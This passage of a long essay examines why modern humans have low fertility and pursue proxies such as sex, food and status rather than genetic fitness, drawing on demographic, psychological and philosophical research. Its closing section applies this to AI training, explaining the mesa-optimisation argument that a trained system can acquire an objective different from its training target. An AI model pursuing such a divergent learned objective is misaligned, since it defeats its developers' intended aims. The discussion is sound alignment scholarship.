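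### Birth rates now

The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A population with low child mortality needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world figure at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In the UN's estimates for 2026, summarized by the bank MUFG in *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), Saudi Arabia is the only one of the 20 largest economies above 2.1, at 2.27. Indonesia is at 2.08, India at 1.93, and the lowest of the 20 is at 0.76.

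A population can keep growing for decades after its fertility falls below replacement, because large generations born earlier are still having children. In Japan, fertility fell below replacement in 1974, deaths first exceeded births in 2005, and the population began to shrink in 2012 (*Replacement Fertility*, 2024). The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). In a newer, lower estimate, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that world fertility had probably fallen below replacement that year. They expect the population to peak in 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026).

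Fitness is relative, so these figures alone don't show that anyone has low fitness. If every couple had exactly one child, the population would halve each generation, but no couple would have lower fitness than any other. The puzzle for evolutionary theory is that people who could afford to raise more children choose not to, even though others around them have more.

### Fewer, better-provided children

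One possible answer is that small families leave more descendants in the long run. Parents have limited time, food and money, so each extra child reduces what the others get. Biologists call this the trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where "quality" means a child's own prospects of surviving and reproducing.

When many children die, this trade-off can quickly favour small families. Suppose, for illustration, that a couple with two children can keep 95% of them alive on average, while a couple with four can keep only 45% alive. The first couple ends up with 1.9 surviving children and the second with 1.8. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) reports evidence of such a trade-off in pre-industrial Finland, based on eighteenth- and nineteenth-century church registers covering three generations.

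In a rich country nearly all children survive, so for a small family to have as many grandchildren as a large one, its better-provided children would have to have more children themselves. Suppose that two children from a small family have 2.2 children each, and four children from a large family have 1.8 each. The small family then has 4.4 grandchildren and the large one has 7.2. The children of the small family would need to have 3.6 children each to match the large family.

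But the small family might still catch up if its advantage lasted. The table shows what would happen if every later generation kept the same averages.

| Generation | Line that began with two children | Line that began with four children |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 4 |
| Grandchildren | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Great-grandchildren | 9.7 | 13.0 |
| Fourth generation | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| Fifth generation | 46.9 | 42.0 |

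The small family takes the lead only in the fifth generation, after perhaps 150 years, and only because its descendants keep their advantage throughout. Researchers who count only children or grandchildren could therefore miss an eventual benefit, and for a long time hardly anyone had the records to trace later generations.

### Four generations in Sweden

*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) studied a cohort of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to find their descendants up to the end of 2009. The data also included the social position of the cohort members' parents and how many children those parents had. The parents averaged 3.2 children and the cohort members 1.7.

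Small families did produce more successful children. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, after allowing for the parents' social position. They were also much more likely to go to university. These benefits were larger in families already well off. Goodman and colleagues say this may be because the welfare state gives every child a basic education, but siblings in richer families have to share extras such as private tuition.

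The advantages shrank but lasted through to the parents' great-grandchildren. The size of the original family explained 2% of the variation in education among the children and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

They did not lead to more descendants, however. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but not enough to offset their greater number. In later generations, descendants of small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they did not have more children. The small family in the table overtakes the large one because its descendants keep having more children than the large family's descendants, which the descendants of small Swedish families did not do.

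The oldest cohort members had great-grandchildren by 2009, but many of these descendants were still too young to have finished having children. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness with a sum over living descendants:

fitness = Σ *r* · *v*

Here *r* is the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, and *v* is the number of further children the descendant can expect, given their age, sex and existing children. A grandchild who can expect 1.6 more children contributes 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. A great-grandchild with the same expectation contributes half as much.

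This estimate rose almost linearly with the number of children a cohort member had and did not level off even in the largest families, so the number that would have maximised fitness was far above the average of 1.7. The number of children alone accounted for 71% of the variation in the estimate.

Members of richer lineages also had children later. In the original cohort, they had their first child at 27.2 on average, compared with 25.8 in poorer lineages. As a result, richer lineages had fewer great-grandchildren by 2009, but this did not put them at a long-term disadvantage. Having children early makes a lineage grow faster if each generation is larger than the last, but shrink sooner if each generation is smaller.

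Like many such studies, this one compares people who chose their own family size. Healthy couples who love children may have large families and raise children who do the same, which could hide a real disadvantage of having many. Sweden also has an unusually generous welfare state, and the records cover no famine or invasion, so they cannot be used to test some theorists' suggestion that wealthy lineages gain their advantage in disasters, when poorer ones die out. But Colleran notes that even in models it has proved extremely hard to create conditions in which late-breeding, low-fertility lineages outcompete others.

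The results fit a proposal by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan much better. Kaplan suggested that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to limit their families accordingly, because these advantages used to give their children a better chance of surviving and reproducing. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education, though nearly every child survives anyway. The spending still makes the child more successful, but success no longer brings more grandchildren. If Kaplan is right, a child's prospects are themselves a proxy for reproductive success, and the Swedish parents who wanted better prospects for their children secured them.

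### Status without extra children

Men with high status have had more children in many pre-industrial societies, so a drive for status makes evolutionary sense. *Social versus reproductive success* (Vining, 1986) called the absence of this pattern in modern societies the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. The review found that people with more wealth, success or measured aptitude generally had fewer children. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Sociobiologists cited this group most often to support their theory.

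Later data make the pattern look less universal. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* describes a study of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, in which those with higher scores on military aptitude tests had more children, while a study in Iceland found the reverse. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers, which rules out many differences between families as explanations. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest group had 0.14 more. If successful men were using their advantages to have as many children as possible, one would expect a gain much larger than 0.14.

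Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, investigated why higher-status men no longer have more children. In a representative sample of French-Canadian men, status did not correlate with the number of children. Pérusse then used how often the men had sex to estimate how many children they might have fathered without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate, a correlation of almost 0.8. This is remarkably strong for a survey, but it relies on men's reports of their own sex lives, which they may exaggerate. If even a weaker version of the result is right, status still leads to more sex, but contraception and monogamy prevent this from leading to more children.

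This explanation leaves out the part of Kaplan's proposal about delay. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan and colleagues suggest that people now put off having children because they spend longer in education and training, and because the threat of divorce makes them choosier about a partner. Someone can intend to have two children, spend years getting ready for them and end up with one. This person has not chosen to have a single child the way a couple chooses to use a condom on a given night.

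### Copying small families

People may also have small families because others do. Colleran reviews models in which family size spreads culturally, much as accents or fashions do. Unlike genes, which pass only from parents to children, ideas can also come from teachers, friends and celebrities. A teacher with one child may influence hundreds of pupils, many more people than a neighbour with six children is likely to influence. A preference that leads people to have fewer children can therefore spread if it helps them reach positions where others copy them. Because high positions such as chief executive are much scarcer than opportunities to become a parent, competition for them favours people who put their careers first.

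Education can speed up the spread of a preference for small families. In a model by Ihara and Feldman, parents pass on a slight preference for education, and educated communities get more of their values from teachers and other non-parents. The preference for small families then spreads along with schooling, faster than it could if children learned it only from their parents. Another model, by Newson and colleagues, assumes that relatives encourage one another to have children slightly more than non-relatives do. As people move away for work and study, they hear less from relatives, and the family size considered normal gradually falls.

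*Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) studied 22 Polish communities where families were still large. Fertility converged on a smaller family size as a community's average education rose, and individual characteristics did not explain the effect. So a woman's family size seems to depend partly on how educated her neighbours are. Isolated groups are consistent with this. Old Order Anabaptists, such as the Amish, often have many children while living among Americans who have few.

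Most models of copying start with high-status people who already have small families, so they cannot explain why those people began having fewer children. It is also hard to tell whether the copiers choose small families deliberately. A woman might see that her successful friends have two children and conclude that a small family would help her too. Or she might copy their schooling, careers and late marriages, and end up with two children as a by-product. Only in the first case has she chosen a small family as a means to something else, but the birth records would look the same in both.

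### Foresight and control over conception

The anthropologist Jerome Barkow and the biologist Nancy Burley argued in 1980 that intelligence can itself lower fertility. An animal that doesn't connect mating with birth cannot deliberately avoid pregnancy, but people can foresee the pain, danger and work of having children and act to avoid them. In Dennett's terms, a Popperian creature can reject motherhood before trying it, just as it can reject a jump from a cliff. On this account, small families become likely once women have both foresight and enough control over conception to act on it.

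Burley also proposed that selection had already responded to this danger by keeping women from knowing when they are fertile. *Self-Deception about Fecundity in Women* models this hypothesis and describes how a woman who wanted to avoid pregnancy might lose interest in sex around the days she believed to be most fertile. If she had the wrong days, she would conceive anyway. Women who misjudged their fertile days could therefore have had more children than women who judged them correctly, and selection would then have favoured misjudging them. Women are generally bad at recognising their fertile days, although this ignorance could have evolved for other reasons.

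*Biased Birth Rates*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, cites surveys showing that the number of children couples have depends partly on how much control each spouse has. Husbands in Malaysia want more children than their wives do, and couples there tend to have fewer children when the wife has more bargaining power. In Brazil, couples have fewer children when more of the household's unearned income belongs to the wife. Unearned income is a good measure of bargaining power because a woman keeps it if she stays home with a baby, whereas she would lose wages. The surveys don't show why husbands' and wives' preferences differ. Wives might want fewer children simply because they do more of the work.

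Foresight alone cannot explain when birth rates fell, since people knew long before then that sex leads to pregnancy. Something else must also have changed, perhaps women's power in the household, the cost of raising a successful child, or neighbours' opinions about family size. These explanations can all be true at once. A couple might want to pay for two children's education, have picked up the idea of a two-child family from friends, and use the pill to avoid having a third.

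### Selection on fertility today

People who have more children pass on more of their genes, so selection continues in populations that use contraception. Goodman and colleagues mention that one of the most consistent findings from studies of modern populations is selection for having a first child earlier. Whether selection will also raise birth rates depends on the heritability of family size, which is the share of its variation within a population that comes from genetic differences.

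*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews twin and family studies, most of which put the genetic share of variation in fertility at 20–40% in modern populations. Among Danish women, it was close to zero for those born before the demographic transition and rose as high as 40–50% during the transition. This makes sense if genetic differences in how much people want children, or how carefully they plan, had little effect until people could choose how many to have.

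Their model uses a standard formula for the response to selection:

Δ*f* = (*h*²/*g*) · (θ − *f*)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, *h*² is the heritability of fertility, *g* is the number of five-year steps in a generation, and θ is the average number of children in the family that a child grows up in. θ is larger than *f* because big families contain more children. For example, if two families have one and three children, the average family has two children, but the average child comes from a family with (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5 children.

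Collins and Page set *h*² at 0.3 and *g* at 6. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. In that distribution, θ is always *f* + 1, so fertility rises by 0.3/6 = 0.05 children every five years, whatever level it starts from. Europe's rate was about 1.6 in 2010–15, and 17 five-year steps bring it to 2.45 by the end of the century, very close to the 2.46 in their full simulation. They project a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion in the UN's latest projection.

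The model is easy to check against past data because its arithmetic is simple, and it fits them poorly. Japan's fertility has been below replacement since 1974. By the formula, it should have risen by half a child per woman since then, but it has fallen further. Collins and Page acknowledge that their projections assume no new lifestyle or environmental change pushes fertility down again. The record so far suggests that such changes have been frequent and have outweighed selection, though selection may still have an effect.

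*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models the opposing effects of inheritance and culture on fertility. In the model, children tend to inherit their parents' preferences about family size but can copy a lifestyle from anyone. When a single low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among people already inclined towards it, and fertility falls. People who still prefer large families then have more children, who tend to share their preference, and fertility eventually recovers. But if new lifestyles keep appearing, some of those children find one that suits them, and low fertility can persist even while the population keeps responding to selection.

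Even without new lifestyles, birth rates may not recover, because a high-fertility group grows only if enough of its children stay in it. Suppose its women have 1.3 daughters each, well above replacement, but only 70% of the daughters go on to have large families. Each woman then has 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 successors, and the group shrinks by 9% per generation unless outsiders join. Mothers' and daughters' family sizes would still be correlated, so such a correlation is not enough to predict a recovery.

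The correlation is not very stable either. Kolk and colleagues say that it has grown over time, but *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related* found that in France it roughly halved between women born in the late 1920s and the generation born in the 1960s. A lasting rise in births seems possible in the long run, but we can't predict its size or timing from present evidence.

If selection does prevail, it may change what people want. Collins and Page cite American estimates of 24–76% for the heritability of people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size. When sex reliably led to children, a stronger desire for children did little to increase how many people had. Now that people can have sex without having children, those who want children most have the most. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a well-informed agent would do best to care only about descendants. Selection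 could be moving people slightly in that direction, though wanting to raise a large family differs from wanting many descendants.

### Who is deliberate about what

Contraceptive users fit the definition of deliberate proxy pursuit, but only for the link between sex and conception. They seek sex as a goal and know that it differs from having a baby. They can do this without knowing anything about natural selection. A French couple practising withdrawal in 1790 understood the relevant facts as well as a biologist who uses condoms does today, although the biologist could also explain why sex is pleasant.

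The same people are usually much less deliberate about the rest. Parents who stop at two children so that both can go to university are pursuing their children's success, and they may well have thought hard about money, housing and careers. But few of them have considered how this will affect the number of their great-grandchildren, and before Goodman and colleagues studied the question, nobody could have told them with much confidence. Someone who has absorbed the local idea of a normal family may not have thought about family size at all. A person who decides to take the pill can therefore understand one gap perfectly and never have considered others, which makes it hard to place the couple at the deliberate end of a single scale from reflex to deliberation.

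Most people want children, many go through years of fertility treatment to have them, and some who can't have them adopt. But almost nobody seems to want as many descendants as possible. Sperm donation is a good test of this, because a donor can have genetic children without paying for them, raising them or even meeting them. Most men never apply to donate. If they cared about their fitness as such, they would compete fiercely for the places, even though clinics turn many applicants away and many countries limit how many families one donor can help.

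## Whether reflection corrects or entrenches the pursuit of proxies

People often change how they pursue food, sex and status after thinking about what they want. Reflection means thinking about one's own desires and deciding whether to endorse, change or resist them. To judge whether reflection corrects the pursuit of proxies, we first need to know which goal it would move people towards.

Whether reflection corrects the pursuit of a proxy depends on the standard used. A couple who think ahead and buy condoms have probably moved further from genetic fitness, but they may be serving the aims they would still hold after thinking them over. Reflection can also make someone better at getting the proxy, as when a person skips lunch to enjoy a large dinner more.

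### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of considered aims in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished first-order desires, such as craving a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wishing the craving would go away. He was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that makes them act. A doctor who wants to feel a patient's craving for a drug in order to understand it has a second-order desire but no such volition, because the doctor doesn't want to take the drug.

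Frankfurt called creatures without second-order volitions "wantons", and counted all non-human animals and young children among them. A wanton can reason and have conflicting desires, but it doesn't care which one it acts on. On this view, a chimpanzee that keeps pointing at the larger pile of candy may be frustrated, but it doesn't wish the candy tempted it less.

Frankfurt distinguishes three kinds of addict. An unwilling addict wants to resist the craving and experiences it as an outside force. A wanton addict never considers whether to resist it. A willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would not give it up, and may have reached that view after thinking about the drug as carefully as the unwilling addict did. Frankfurt's theory therefore explains what it is to take sides among one's own desires, but it gives no reason to expect people to side against a proxy.

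Pomona College course notes on the paper include the questions of why we should stop at the second order, since a person could also doubt their second-order desires, and whether these higher desires are always what the person really wants. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles put more weight on identifying wholeheartedly with some desires rather than others. Wholehearted identification stops the regress to ever-higher desires, but people can identify wholeheartedly with a wish they picked up from an advertisement.

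Aims that people have reflected on can be proxies themselves. Someone who diets to look attractive is using a desire for admiration or a partner to overrule a desire for sugar, and both desires probably have an evolutionary history.

### Rebelling against the genes

The biologist Richard Dawkins ended the original edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) with the line "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." He argued that people can do this because they have foresight. Selection cannot favor giving up a short-term advantage for a larger one later, even when every individual would gain if they all fought less. People can imagine that outcome and work out together how to reach it.

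In a later edition, Dawkins answered critics who complained that a writer who explained so much by genes had no right to bring in free will at the end. He replied that genes influence behaviour only statistically, so other influences can override them. People inherit sexual desire but curb it when they need to, and they rebel against their genes "in a small way" whenever they use contraception.

This answers the charge of determinism, but "rebellion" is a misleading word for contraception. Selection never gave people the aim of leaving descendants, so a couple using contraception has no such aim to rebel against. They inherited wants for sex, comfort and the success of the children they already have, and contraception helps them satisfy more of these at once.

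The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich, in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), developed Dawkins's closing line into a programme. He describes people as "robots" that genes built to copy those genes, and says they rebel by learning this and then reforming how they think, so that they can set their own goals. Stanovich chooses words like "robot" and "vehicle" because he expects the disturbing picture to motivate the reforms. This psychological prediction could be wrong even if everything he says about genes is right.

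Harold Thimbleby, a sceptical reviewer, would rather adapt social structures to human needs than rebel against human nature (*Break the shackles of genes and memes*). The feeding trials offer some support for this view, since people ate hundreds of kilocalories less a day when researchers changed the texture of their food, without having to change how they thought.

### Reason as a servant

Two and a half centuries earlier, David Hume had denied in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason can oppose a desire. He argued that we learn through reason what exists and what causes what, but that this knowledge moves us only if we already care about the result. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

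Hume thinks reason can correct a desire in two situations. The desire may rest on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit they wrongly think is delicious, or the person may have chosen means that won't work. In both cases, he thinks the desire gives way as soon as the person sees the mistake.

On this account, new information can't remove a liking that never rested on a belief, such as the enjoyment of a calorie-free sweetener. But Hume overestimated how easily desires give way. The cocaine users kept pressing a button they had called worthless, even though they saw that it got them nothing.

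Hume argues that what people call a struggle between reason and passion is a struggle between calm and violent passions. Some passions, such as kindness to children or a general wish for one's own good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. He defines strength of mind as the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones. On this account, reflection can help by reminding people of what they calmly want, but it cannot supply an aim on its own.

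Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and judge arguments in conversation. A person trying to persuade others needs arguments for their own side, so people who reason alone tend to find support for what they already think. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects an intuition, but they think it more often rationalises one.

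### Dieting and binding oneself

Dieting is a good test of whether people can act on a considered aim despite a persistent appetite, because researchers can measure the result as body weight. West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, estimate that people lose an average of 5.1 kg on diet and exercise programmes and return to their starting weight about 3.9 years after the programme ends.

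The comparison with similar people who got less help is more encouraging. In an earlier review by the same group, people on the programmes had lost 2.4 kg more than the comparison groups when the programmes ended, and this advantage shrank by only 0.02 kg a month, so it would take ten years to disappear at that rate. The two results are compatible if people who don't join a programme gradually gain weight. Continuing support also helps. In Look AHEAD, an American trial of 5,145 adults with type 2 diabetes, those who had intensive support weighed 4.7% less after eight years than at the start, compared with 2.1% less for the others.

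Some people use a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes them for giving in later, instead of relying on willpower. The economists Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted. Even so, smokers who got the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference remained after a year. If the offer affected only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3/0.11).

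Halpern and colleagues (2015) found the same reluctance in an American trial. When a programme simply paid smokers to quit, 90% accepted, but only 13.7% accepted one that required them to risk $150 of their own money. Among people who would have accepted either programme, risking a deposit worked better. The simple payments still produced more non-smokers overall, because so few people would put down a deposit.

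A deposit contract lets people act on a calm desire while the violent one is weak. It can work well, but most people who would like to change seem unwilling to bind themselves this way. The effect may also end with the contract. In a small weight-loss trial by Volpp and colleagues (2008), people who put down deposits lost about 14 pounds in 16 weeks, compared with 4 in the control group, but three months later the difference was no longer statistically significant.

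### Drugs that change appetite

Appetite drugs are a more direct method because they weaken the desire itself. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, and tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone. Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for twelve weeks and a placebo for another twelve. On semaglutide they ate 24% less when they could eat as much as they liked. They also reported fewer cravings and a weaker preference for fatty food, so they weren't just resisting the same appetite better.

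Taking such a drug can be a clear case of acting on a second-order volition. A person who wants to be less hungry takes something that reduces their hunger. But someone might also take it for a simpler reason, such as pleasing a doctor, so taking the drug doesn't by itself prove that a person has reflected on their desires.

These drugs are now common. *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (Witters, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults have tried them for weight loss, and that obesity rates are still falling. *GLP-1 Use Reaches 8.5% of Great Britain Households in August* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that about 2.6 million adults in Great Britain take weight-loss medication, 700,000 more than in February. American regulators approved a semaglutide pill for weight loss in December 2025. About ten weeks later, more people were starting on the pill each week than on the injection, according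 to *Oral Semaglutide Uptake Near Injectable Levels Within 3 Months* (Steinzor, 2026). Not everyone wants a smaller appetite, though. *Weight Loss Drugs* (YouGov, 2026) found that 28% of American adults were interested in semaglutide after reading that it suppresses appetite and can cause side effects such as nausea.

The best evidence that the drug itself keeps weight down comes from trials in which some people are switched to a placebo without knowing it. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic Care?* summarises one such trial, SURMOUNT-4, in which participants lost 20.9% of their weight in 36 weeks on tirzepatide. Those who then switched to a placebo regained 14%, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5%. Someone who began at 100 kg would fall to 79 kg, then rise to 90 kg on the placebo or drop to 75 kg on the drug. *Weight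 Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* reports that participants in a similar semaglutide trial gained 6.9% in the 48 weeks after switching to a placebo.

West and colleagues combined 37 studies of people who had stopped taking weight-loss drugs, including older drugs, and compared these people with others who had finished diet and exercise programmes.

| Treatment | Weight lost by the end | Regain per month | Estimated time until all the weight returns |
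|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and exercise programmes | 5.1 kg | 0.1 kg | 3.9 years |
| All weight-loss drugs | 8.3 kg | 0.4 kg | 1.7 years |
| Semaglutide and tirzepatide | 14.7 kg | 0.8 kg | 1.5 years |

The last figure is an extrapolation, because no study in that group followed people for more than a year after they stopped. People who lose more weight regain it faster, but drug users regained faster even when West and colleagues compared equal losses. One suggestion in the review is that programmes teach skills that people keep using, whereas a drug makes those skills seem less necessary. But behavioural support during or after drug treatment did not slow the regain, which counts against this explanation. Perhaps appetite comes back, and at a lower weight it is stronger than most people can resist for long.

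People who stop taking weight-loss drugs do not always regain the weight. *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists* describes a study in which patients on a carbohydrate-restricted diet regained almost nothing. *Post-cessation Weight Regain After Weight Management Medications* reports an average regain of 7.2% of body weight in about a year, but only 4.2% in a large group of ordinary clinic patients, and it interprets the lower figure cautiously.

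In ordinary use, over half of patients stop taking the drug within a year and 72% within two. Cost and side effects are common reasons, so most of those who stop probably still want, on reflection, to be thinner, even as the weight returns. The drug lets people act on that aim, but it doesn't give them lasting control over their appetite.

### Finding reasons for what one already wants

Smokers are a good group in which to look for the opposite effect, because they have an obvious reason to think about their behaviour but are also tempted to excuse it. Fotuhi and colleagues (2013) repeatedly surveyed smokers in four countries about beliefs such as "smoking helps you concentrate" and "the medical evidence is exaggerated". Those who quit came to hold these beliefs less strongly, and those who relapsed returned to them, as one would expect if people adjust their reasons to fit their behaviour.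 However, the surveys cannot completely rule out that the beliefs changed first and caused people to quit or relapse.

In 1976 the psychologists Evans and Wason gave people a logic puzzle along with its supposed solution, so that they had an answer before they had reasons for it. Different groups got different solutions. People readily explained why theirs was right and felt confident in their explanations, even when the solution was wrong.

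Most research on motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they want to be true, concerns politics. A meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues (2019) covered 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found that people judged information more favourably when it supported their own side, with an average correlation of about 0.25. The pattern is well established, but its cause is less certain because people on opposite sides also start with different beliefs. Even someone with no stake in a conclusion can reasonably doubt evidence that contradicts what they already know.

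Kahan and colleagues reported that people who were better with numbers were more biased when they interpreted data about gun control, apparently because they used their skill selectively. Later replications have found weaker and less consistent evidence for this. It is safer to conclude that being good at reasoning doesn't reliably protect people from bias than that it makes them more biased.

Other people's arguments may correct a person's mistakes better than private reflection does. Trouche and colleagues (2016) asked people to justify their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from somebody else. Of the participants who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory that people are lazy about checking their own reasons and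 much better at checking other people's. It also suggests that a smoker might learn more from arguing with a friend than from thinking alone.

### Planning for more of the proxy

People can also think carefully about how to pursue a proxy without deceiving themselves, as when they plan how to get drugs or when they use contraception. Switching to diet drinks can serve both a proxy, sweet taste, and the considered aim of staying healthy.

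Even abstinence can be part of such a plan. Some cannabis users stop for a few weeks because the drug affects them less than it used to, and some heroin users have gone through withdrawal so that a smaller, cheaper dose would work again. An observer who saw only this period might think they were trying to quit. To tell the difference, the observer would have to know what they planned to do afterwards, or offer them a way to lose the desire for good, which an unwilling addict should accept and a willing one should refuse.

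### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar offer in a thought experiment. A machine could give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to connect to it for life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

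Nozick's imaginary experience machine separates a felt reward from the thing in the world that normally produces it. People have every reason to connect if they want only the pleasure of company, but wanting actual friends is a strong reason to refuse. Dan Weijers (2014) asked students whether they would connect to a version of the machine, and 84% refused.

People might refuse to enter an experience machine just because they prefer the life they already have. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in one and could leave. Only about half wanted to leave, whether he told them nothing about their real life or told them that they were really a rich artist in Monaco. When he told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine.

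Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how much the status quo matters. Suppose that some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest stay where they are. If 84% refuse to enter and 50% choose to leave, then 50% always choose reality, 16% always choose the machine, and 34% stay where they are. These figures are only illustrative, because the studies asked different people about different situations, but they suggest that fewer people value reality for its own sake than responses to Nozick's version imply.

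Leaving the machine also has drawbacks, since a person would lose everyone they thought they knew. Weijers tried to remove both problems by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of the enjoyable parts in the machine. Respondents were almost evenly divided about what was best for him.

Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to connect to a machine, and even more willing to take one that helped them function better. This may help to explain why many people who would hate the idea of the machine find appetite drugs acceptable, since the drugs change a desire but leave the person in contact with the world.

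A parent who refuses the experience machine because their children need them cares about those children, and not just about the feeling of being a parent. But caring about one's children is still different from wanting reproductive fitness.

### Learning about evolution

In the cases where reflection corrected something, the person already had an aim that conflicted with the appetite and found a way to act on that aim, such as a deposit, continuing support or a drug. People without a conflicting aim, such as the willing addict, use reflection to get more of what they want. This pattern fits Hume's view better than it fits the idea of a rebellion, because one desire is correcting another.

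It also gives reason to doubt that learning where an appetite came from would change much by itself. A dieter who learns the evolutionary explanation of why doughnuts are tempting learns nothing new about whether to eat one. The explanation might help someone who assumed that a strong craving must be a sign of what the body needs, since this is the kind of false belief that Hume thought reason could correct.

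People who know evolutionary theory well don't seem to adopt fitness as a goal. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who was childless by choice, wrote in 1997 that if his genes didn't like it, they could "go jump in the lake". But that remark is not evidence that the theory changed his mind about having children.

Brem and colleagues (2003) asked American college students how accepting evolution would affect people. Many expected bad effects, such as more selfishness and a weaker sense of purpose, and even students who accepted evolution shared some of these worries. The study did not measure how anyone later behaved. A better test would be to teach one group of dieters why sugar appeals to them, give another group ordinary advice about food, and compare the groups' weight and stated aims a few years later.

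## Whether human evolution is evidence about AI training

People who understand evolution still want food, sex, status and children, not genetic fitness. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI take this as a warning about how companies train AI systems. Their argument has four steps.

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for fitness.
2. The result was a species that wants proxies for fitness, such as sweetness and sexual pleasure.
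3. When people became able to understand fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal. They used their new abilities to get more of the proxies, for example by inventing contraceptives.
4. So training an AI system on a target need not make the system want that target, even if it comes to understand the target perfectly well.

The conclusion is only "need not", but people on both sides often argue as if it were "will not". *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue, gives the careful version of the argument. Evolution is the only process known to have created general intelligence, and humans did not end up with evolution's target. Alignment, a match between an AI system's aims and those its designers intended, therefore does not happen automatically. One case is enough to refute the claim that alignment is automatic, but it is much weaker evidence about how often alignment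 fails.

### Two processes that judge by results

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In gradient descent, the training program measures the error after each batch of examples, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and *w* is 1, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error is −16, so raising *w* a little will reduce the error. Raising *w* by 0.05 times the size of the slope takes it to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76.

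Unlike AI training, natural selection has no gradient to follow. Mutation produces variants in every direction, and those that happen to do better leave more copies. But in both processes, an aim makes a difference only through the behaviour it causes.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, built a theory on this. They consider a network that has learned to search through possible actions for those that score well on some objective of its own. If *B* is the objective that the developers train on and *M* is the network's own, then:

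best θ = argmax over θ of E[*B*(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[*M*(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, π for a way of acting, and E for an average over the training situations. Training chooses the weights by how well the resulting behaviour scores on *B*, and *M* matters only because it produces that behaviour. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score, and only a maze with blue doors would reveal the difference.

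Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an illustration. Natural selection corresponds to the training process, and the brain to the optimiser it produced. A decision not to have children shows that the brain's objective can differ from the one selection optimised for. In a footnote, they call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Later writers have often relied on it more heavily.

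Their reasons for expecting proxies are more useful than the illustration. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Feeling pain makes that calculation unnecessary. This resembles Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about liking food, and it could apply to any trained system whose real target takes a lot of computation to evaluate.

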